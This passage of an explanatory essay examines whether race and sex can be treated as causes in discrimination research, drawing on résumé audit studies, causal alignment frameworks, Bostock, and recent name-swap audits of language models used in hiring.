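An argument against sex as a variable would be suspect if it also ruled out most of social science. Class is a good test because it is usually taken to consist of income, occupation and education. If a researcher wants to measure the effect of being working class on health with all three held fixed, it is hard to say what is left to measure. Most people would say the question is badly posed, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find the same problem with sex.

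The argument still allows researchers to study the parts that make up a status such as race or gender. An economist can estimate how an extra $2,000 a year affects the risk of default. Income also depends on social practices, but that alone does not make it unusable. If it did, debts and credit files would be unusable too. The problem arises only when a model treats a status and its own parts as separate causes.

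The argument also does not rule out studying a whole status at once. People who become citizens gain the right to vote, to stay in the country and to hold certain jobs. Researchers could compare them with similar people who narrowly missed a deadline to estimate the effect of citizenship as a whole. But they could not hold all the rights fixed and measure the effect of citizenship on its own.

The essay in Phenomenal World applies this to studies that try to determine whether race or class explains an inequality. It argues that the same relations of subordination are part of both, so it is a mistake to attribute a separate share of the inequality to each. But the overlap is only partial, since some Black people are rich and some White people are poor. A researcher can compare how police treat these groups and learn something about how treatment varies with race and income. The essay objects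 to the further claim that a certain percentage of the gap is "really" due to class.

Its other example shows how much such percentages depend on the diagram. Suppose Black workers earn $5 an hour less than White workers, and $3 of this arises because employers sort them into different jobs. The direct effect of race is $5 if the diagram includes only race and wages, but $2 if it also has a node for type of job. Adding more nodes could bring it down to zero. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about this labor market and still report different amounts of discrimination. A causal modeler can fairly answer that each figure is well defined once the researcher lists the nodes. But anyone who then claims that employers discriminate by $2 and not $5 is judging that sorting people into jobs doesn't count as discrimination.

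### What follows for a model's inputs

Suppose a university trains a model to predict which applicants will finish a degree. It deletes the sex column but keeps the number of math courses each applicant took. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the link between men and math is part of what sex is, the university still takes sex into account when it uses the course counts.

Like acting on race, this is not necessarily wrong. The university could defend the input for a physics degree, because students who know no calculus will struggle even if their schools treated them unfairly. It would be harder to defend for a law degree if the courses predict completion only because the faculty has been more welcoming to the kind of student who takes them. Although math is equally separate from the sex column in both cases, they differ in what the degree requires and who should bear the burden of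 earlier unfairness.

The Berkeley case also needs a defense of this kind. Equal treatment within each department shows that the committees did not favor men overall. But a university also decides how many places each department has. If it gave few places to the subjects that women chose, the "indirect" effect of sex depended on the university's own budget decisions, and someone would have to judge whether those decisions were fair.

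The argument also removes a common reason for preferring blind models, which is that they leave sex out of the decision. Other reasons to ban the sex column remain good even if income and occupation are partly constitutive of sex. A regulator can easily check whether a lender uses the column, and a bank that refuses to use it tells women that it will not charge them more for being women. The argument does not affect comparisons of calibration and error rates either, because they do not require sex to be a separable cause.

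Whether a feature is an effect of sex or part of it matters less for counterfactual fairness than for the direct-effect standard. Kusner and colleagues' simplest method excludes every feature that depends on the protected attribute, so it would leave the feature out either way. They also recommend treating the causes of a protected attribute as protected, so that a mother's race would count along with her child's. The difficulty returns when a developer tries to recover useful information from the excluded features. For instance, estimating what a woman's math record would have been if she were a man requires a view about which man she would have been.

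Even someone who rejects the third premise cannot use a causal model alone to decide which inputs to allow. If sex is only a bodily trait and department choice is merely an effect of it, the causal diagram still does not show whether a university may count that effect against an applicant. Applied to the same diagram, Pearl's direct-effect standard allows this and counterfactual fairness forbids it.

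## Causal models that accept social construction

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, each randomly given a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. The White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

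Many researchers consider experiments like this the best test for discrimination, but it is hard to say what Bertrand and Mullainathan manipulated. They did not change anyone's race, because the applicants didn't exist. They changed the names on the résumés but were not studying prejudice against names. If names and schools are part of race, as some thick constructionists think, nobody could change an applicant's race and leave the rest of the résumé as it was.

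### Perceived race as the cause

In 2011 Donald Rubin and James Greiner proposed a way around Rubin's old objection that nobody can assign race to a person. They treat the employer's perception of race as the cause, which a researcher can change by changing the applicant's name. The effect also has a clear starting point, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so the applicant's schooling and work history count as background that the researcher can hold fixed.

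In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) accepts that the experiment concerns what employers believed but objects that the proposal depends on details that don't matter. We can tell that a company discriminates without knowing how many people read each résumé or when they noticed the name. Perceived race also cannot replace race throughout a causal diagram. An applicant may lack a qualification because a school mistreated her years ago, and the current employer's perception of her did not cause that.

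Greiner and Rubin could add the school's perception to the diagram as another cause. The diagram would then need a separate perception for every school, landlord and employer in her life, and it would still not show why they all perceived the same thing.

The proposal also addresses cases of mistaken identity, such as the White applicant named Jamal. Weinberger thinks a causal model of discrimination can reasonably leave these cases out because they are exceptions in a society where people usually identify one another's race as that society defines it.

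### Race as a bundle of sticks

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested breaking race into parts. Their 2025 slide presentation, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, lists three problems with treating race as a cause: nobody can manipulate it, nearly everything else about a person comes after it, and its meaning is unstable. Their partial solution is for researchers to pick one "stick", such as a name or skin tone, that they can change and that is relevant to their question.

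The components of race, which Wasow and Sen call "sticks", can matter differently in different places. They quote research that found skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, where most people identify as Black. In Guatemala, the categories matter more.

Weinberger objects that this does not explain how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names. They used birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one group, then ran a survey to check which race people associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which belonged disproportionately to Black men but did not sound Black to the respondents. If a name were simply a part of race, Maurice should have worked as well as Jamal. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed names from which an employer would infer the applicant's race.

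Kohler-Hausmann also worried that changing one element of race might change the whole category. If researchers sent employers in a city enough résumés from applicants named Jamal, those employers might revise their ideas about who has that name. Mossé and colleagues reply that researchers can ignore this possibility in small experiments, but not for a policy that affects everyone.

### Names as signals

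Weinberger proposes that the experiment tests the effect of race by manipulating a signal of it. His model has three variables: the category C (race), the signal S (the name) and the outcome Y (a callback). An ordinary intervention on S would make the name independent of race, so the employer could not infer race from it. In a signal manipulation, the researcher instead sets S to the value it would have if C were different. For example, a Black applicant is given a name he might have had if he were White, but he remains Black.

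Weinberger compares this to testing whether a painting sold for a high price because it was authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. An original is worth more only because people care about authenticity. Yet authenticity differs from the certificates and expert opinions that indicate it, and Weinberger thinks race can likewise be socially constructed and still differ from the signs people use to recognize it.

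The idea also covers studies in which researchers don't change names. One study of police stops compared the racial makeup of drivers stopped by day and by night, assuming that darkness keeps officers from seeing signals of a driver's race. A larger disparity by day would then be evidence that officers were using race.

Weinberger admits that the method has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. This does not show that Clinton's gender had no effect on how voters saw her, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A better test might have had the man smile less. But once researchers start adjusting everything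 that people interpret in light of gender, it's unclear where they should stop. The method is easier to apply to résumés because they give an employer few other clues to race.

He nonetheless thinks it would be a mistake to give up causal claims about race. The law has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone for being Black from one who just dislikes that person, and it can do so only if race can have a causal effect of its own.

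Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger has to classify every relevant feature as a signal of race rather than part of it, including both the applicant's name and the features the researcher holds fixed, such as the applicant's university. Race itself would then include little beyond appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view. Weinberger could answer that race would still include the social status itself, just as a painting is still authentic without its certificates. This answer is reasonable for names but less convincing for a feature like living in a segregated neighborhood, which looks more like part of a low status than a sign of it.

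### Race as a judgment by the observer

Rose models how an observer arrives at a perception of race. A function r(X) takes everything the observer sees about a person, X, and returns a number from 0 (seen as entirely White) to 1 (seen as entirely Black). The observer then chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

U(a, r(X), X)

X appears twice because the same fact can matter in two ways. An employer may value a degree for the skills it indicates, and the degree may also affect how Black the applicant seems. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using data on applicants and decisions without further assumptions. They need a cue that changes perceived race and ought not to matter otherwise, or a reason to think that two different applicants are equally valuable to the employer.

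The race people infer from a name can differ widely from the race on birth records. About 80% of US children named Bria and about 80% of those named Tamika are listed as Black on their birth records. But in one survey, fewer than 30% of people associated Bria with being Black, compared with almost 90% for Tamika. Mothers of Brias were nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. If being seen as Black lowers the callback rate by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier résumé example, the name Tamika would lower it by about 4.5 points compared with a name that everyone reads as White, and Bria by less than 1.5. An experimenter who chose names from birth records alone could therefore find a lot of discrimination or very little, depending on which names they picked.

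Rose also criticizes the common practice of controlling for as many characteristics as possible. In a survey of Americans in their late twenties and early thirties, Black workers earned roughly 25% less than White workers. Controlling for sex, year of birth and region reduced the gap to about 20%, and controlling for education removed about half of the remaining gap. But the full set of controls, which also included test scores, reduced the difference in skin shade between the groups by about 5%, and also reduced the difference in how often listeners thought a speaker sounded Black. The adjusted wage gap is therefore between workers whom employers may have seen as less racially different. Rose calculates that if employers judge race by speech, the reduction in the wage gap that earlier researchers attributed to skills should be 40% smaller.

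Rose accepts that his model cannot identify discrimination without a claim about what ought to matter to an employer. The model also treats perceived race as one number, which the employer considers alongside the rest of the résumé. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it is a mistake to separate the two.

### How perceived race changes the rest of the file

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, who studies a society that believes in witches. She shows people two versions of a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips. In one version, the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and people see a witch casting a spell. In the other, they see a woman talking to herself. Ursula, however, might describe the two versions as the same behavior by two kinds of women.

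They think race works similarly. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black arrestee and a White arrestee, neither of whom has any prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, the clean record will be more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. If police arrested both people in a mostly Black neighborhood, the White arrestee's presence there will be more surprising. Giving the two people identical records therefore makes them differ in how surprising those records are.

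In 2022 Johann Gaebler and others found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when their arrest charges, prior arrests and other recorded facts were the same. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that it is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same record alike. Someone might think prosecutors should not, because where police watch Black people more closely, a Black arrestee may have committed fewer crimes than a White arrestee with the same record.

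Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to testing for discrimination, only to presenting the choice of controls as a purely statistical matter.

Their argument barely weakens the résumé experiment. If an employer reads "two years as a cashier" less favorably under a Black name, that is one way the name reduces callbacks, and the 3.2 points include it. The argument is a bigger problem for researchers who try to subtract employers' beliefs about class and call the remainder the effect of race. It also weakens any study that treats equal outcomes for equal records as proof of fairness.

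The philosopher Alex Tolbert is agnostic about whether race is a cause. Mossé and colleagues describe several of his concerns. There are many ways to change a person's race, and their effects may vary so much that racial categories explain little. Race and class are also so closely connected that some comparisons may be impossible. If every borrower in a dataset who inherited a fortune is White, we cannot learn from the data how lenders treat Black heirs. An experimenter can invent a Black heir, but the result might apply to very few real people.

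### Two models at different levels

The earlier proposals put race, or a substitute for it, in the same causal diagram as names and schools. Mossé and colleagues use two models instead. They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. The first explanation belongs to a low-level model, in which the exact shade causes pecking, and the second to a high-level model, in which the broad color does.

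An alignment, written τ (tau), connects the two models. It maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. To be useful, the alignment must also be causally consistent, meaning that two procedures always give the same answer:

1. Change the shade in the low-level model, for instance from crimson to cyan. See whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the high-level model.
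2. Translate the change first, which makes it a change from red to blue. Then see whether the bird pecks in the high-level model.

Mossé and colleagues write the condition as

τ(P_low after I) = P_high after τ(I)

Here I is an intervention, and P is the probability of each outcome in the low-level or high-level model. This bird meets the condition, because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue stops it from pecking. A bird that pecked at crimson but not at scarlet would not meet it, because changing an object from blue to red would have no single effect on the bird. In practice, researchers can accept approximate consistency, where the two sides differ by less than a chosen amount.

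The example also shows why modularity is needed only within each model. Nobody can paint an object red without painting it some shade of red, so a diagram with both "red" and "crimson" as nodes could not be modular. But a researcher can change either the shade or the color without directly changing the bird's behavior, so each model is modular on its own. The alignment between the models doesn't have to be modular, because it shows what the colors consist of rather than what causes them.

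For the résumé experiment, the low-level model contains an applicant's name, schooling, work history, appearance and so on. One alignment combines some of these into race, and another keeps only what appears on the résumé. Changing Greg to Jamal is a change in the low-level model. If the alignment for race is causally consistent, the name change reveals the effect of race:

P(callback | do(White)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

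Thick constructionists can accept this, because it lets names and schools be part of race. They might object that being turned away by employers is also part of being Black in America, which would make the callback part of race too. Mossé and colleagues answer that the employer has not yet decided whether to call the applicant back when the experiment begins, so that decision cannot already be part of the applicant's race.

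This is a good answer to the claim that constitutive relations make causal models of race impossible, but it does not show that the equation above is true of any real employer. Whether the equation is true depends on whether the many ways of changing race have similar effects, which Mossé and colleagues treat as largely a question for research.

### Which change counts as changing race

Users of this framework must first decide which features belong to race. Mossé and colleagues list several theories that would give different alignments. They also consider the objection that, on a thick view of race, a person could change race by moving to another neighborhood or attending a historically Black university. They reply that such a choice can carry racial meaning without being enough to change someone's race.

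Even with an agreed list, changing race could mean many things. On a résumé, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" or "Harvard" to "Howard" would change the applicant's most likely race, but the two changes might affect callbacks by different amounts. For gender, an experimenter could change the name or change Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia. If the effects differ, researchers have to choose how to combine them into one figure. An average would reflect the typical experience, but Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on Black women suggests paying more attention to those who are treated worst. Mossé and colleagues mention the maximum and the geometric mean as alternatives. The maximum fits Crenshaw's concern, but the geometric mean does not, because it is zero whenever one change has no effect.

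The comparison also has to matter morally. A résumé with the name Greg may describe many White men, while the same résumé with the name Jamal describes few Black men, because fewer of them had the chance to attend the school it lists. An auditor might still care about this comparison, believing that Black graduates of mostly White schools deserve the same opportunities as their classmates. But the auditor would have to examine every comparison that matters before concluding that an employer does not discriminate.

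#### Make-up and skirts

Suppose a man and a woman with the same résumé interview for the same job, both wearing make-up and a skirt. Their appearance is held fixed, but most people would say this is a poor test of how the employer treats men and women in general. Clothing is part of how gender works, and the man is breaking a rule that the woman is following.

In a single causal diagram, holding clothing fixed implies that it is separate from gender. Mossé and colleagues think this confuses deciding which features are part of gender with deciding which features to hold fixed. An experimenter who wants to know how employers treat men who break gender norms has good reason to put both actors in skirts, precisely because clothing is part of gender. Changing a feature counts as changing gender only if the feature is part of gender, but an experimenter may still hold such a feature fixed to make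 the comparison that matters.

#### Bostock

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether firing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. The justices disagreed about whom to compare him with. In the table, a hypothetical employer fires all gay employees.

| Employee | Fired? | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men (the plaintiff) | Yes | |
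| Woman attracted to men | No | His sex made a difference (majority) |
| Woman attracted to women | Yes | His sex made no difference (dissents) |
| Man attracted to women | No | Breaking a norm for men made a difference |

Mossé and colleagues show that a model could give gender four values by dividing men and women into those who conform to gender norms and those who don't. On that model, an employer who fired a gay man for being gay fired him because of his gender, even if the employer would also have fired a lesbian.

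The four-valued model is more causally consistent than one with only "man" and "woman", where changing a man into a woman only sometimes saves his job. That counts in its favor, but finer categories often improve consistency. Sorting employees into "people this employer would fire" and "people he would keep" would make the model perfectly consistent but explain nothing. Including conformity therefore has to be justified by a view of what gender is and why the law protects it.

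Mossé and colleagues add that people can mean two different things when they say that race caused worse treatment. If we say that Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, we might mean that she could watch it if she were an adult, or that she could watch it if society had different rules for children. Likewise, we can ask how an employer would have treated an applicant of another race, or how the employer would have treated the same applicant if race had worked differently in society. Changing the name on an application can help answer the first question but not the second.

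### One scoring model, two verdicts

The choice of alignment is easy to see in a predictive model, because anyone with access to it can calculate the effect of every change. Suppose an employer's model uses four inputs and recommends an interview for anyone with at least 75 points. It starts with a test score out of 100. It adds 10 points for a degree from a mostly White university instead of a historically Black one, 5 points for an address in a mostly White zip code, and 3 points for a name that sounds Black. Jamal, who went to a historically Black university and lives in a mostly Black zip code, scored 68 on the test.

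| Input | Jamal | Name changed | Name, university and zip code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| University | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Zip code | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Test score | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Total | 71 | 68 | 83 |
| Interview | No | No | Yes |

Two auditors agree on every number in the table but differ on what counts as part of race. The first uses an alignment in which only the name determines the applicant's race, and she finds that the model favors Black applicants by 3 points. The second also counts the university and the zip code as parts of race, and finds that being Black lowers Jamal's score by 12 points and loses him an interview.

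If the employer responded by removing names from the model, the first auditor would find no effect of race. The second auditor would find the model worse, because Jamal would lose his 3 points and the gap would grow to 15. So removing names can make the model look better or worse, depending on the alignment.

The second auditor also has to decide how much must change before Jamal's race does. If changing any two of the three features is enough, his score could rise by 2, 7, 12 or 15 points, and any of these increases except the 2-point one would get him an interview. The average increase is 9 points, but whether he gets an interview depends on which features change.

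Neither auditor changed the test score. The second might think the score is part of race too, because segregated schools affect how well people do on tests. She could still hold it fixed if the job requires the skills the test measures, just as an experimenter might put both actors in skirts. The first auditor could object to the 10 points for the university without calling them racial, if that university's graduates do the job no better than other people with the same test score.

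### Changing names for language models

Researchers now run versions of the résumé experiment on language models, which employers can use to screen applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found moderate differences by race and gender. They concede, in a passage Mossé and colleagues quote, that it is hard to define what it would mean to change only a model's perception of an applicant's race.

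In June 2026 Gao and colleagues reported results for 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released since the start of 2024 either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

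This is good evidence about how these models respond to names. It does not show that Black applicants do better overall, since a screening model could raise Jamal's score for his name and still lower it for his university and address, as in the invented example.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote 48 profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, with no pronouns, ages, locations or schools that might reveal a group. They gave each profile six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). Four models made 7,909 decisions under several sets of instructions, such as to decide directly or to reason step by step first.

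Morla and colleagues repeated identical requests to measure how much a model's scores vary at random. In an earlier draft, they had compared the spread across six names with the difference between two repeated requests, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average 2.53 standard deviations apart, while two random scores differ by only 1.13.

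After correcting this, they found small but consistent differences in four combinations of model and instructions, all in hiring. The groups' average scores differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and White men's names scored lowest each time. The pattern appeared in three of the four models, but three of the four came from the same company, so the result needs replication.

Morla and colleagues used names that conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social class varied along with it, so they do not claim to have isolated race. They describe any difference as a response to everything a name conveys, including race, class and how familiar the name is. They also distinguish their test from counterfactual fairness, because they changed a cue to race rather than race itself in a causal model.

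Other results suggest that measured bias depends heavily on the cue used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating a user's race or gender, including names, dialect, explicit statements and earlier conversations. For each task and model, it identified the direction of bias found with most cues. The result from a single cue did not match that direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. If all these cues are ways of changing race, the models fail the test of causal consistency, because different ways of making the same change have different effects.

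*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether they asked for ratings or rankings made about as much difference as the demographic groups did.

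Auditors can test several cues and report each result separately, so that they don't have to choose one alignment in advance. Names alone would be a poor basis for approving a model. In the comparison of cues, results for names rarely differed from the majority result, but results for dialect did so in six of the nine combinations of task and model tested for race. If a company's software talks to applicants, an audit that changed only their names would therefore reveal little about how the software treats speakers of different dialects.
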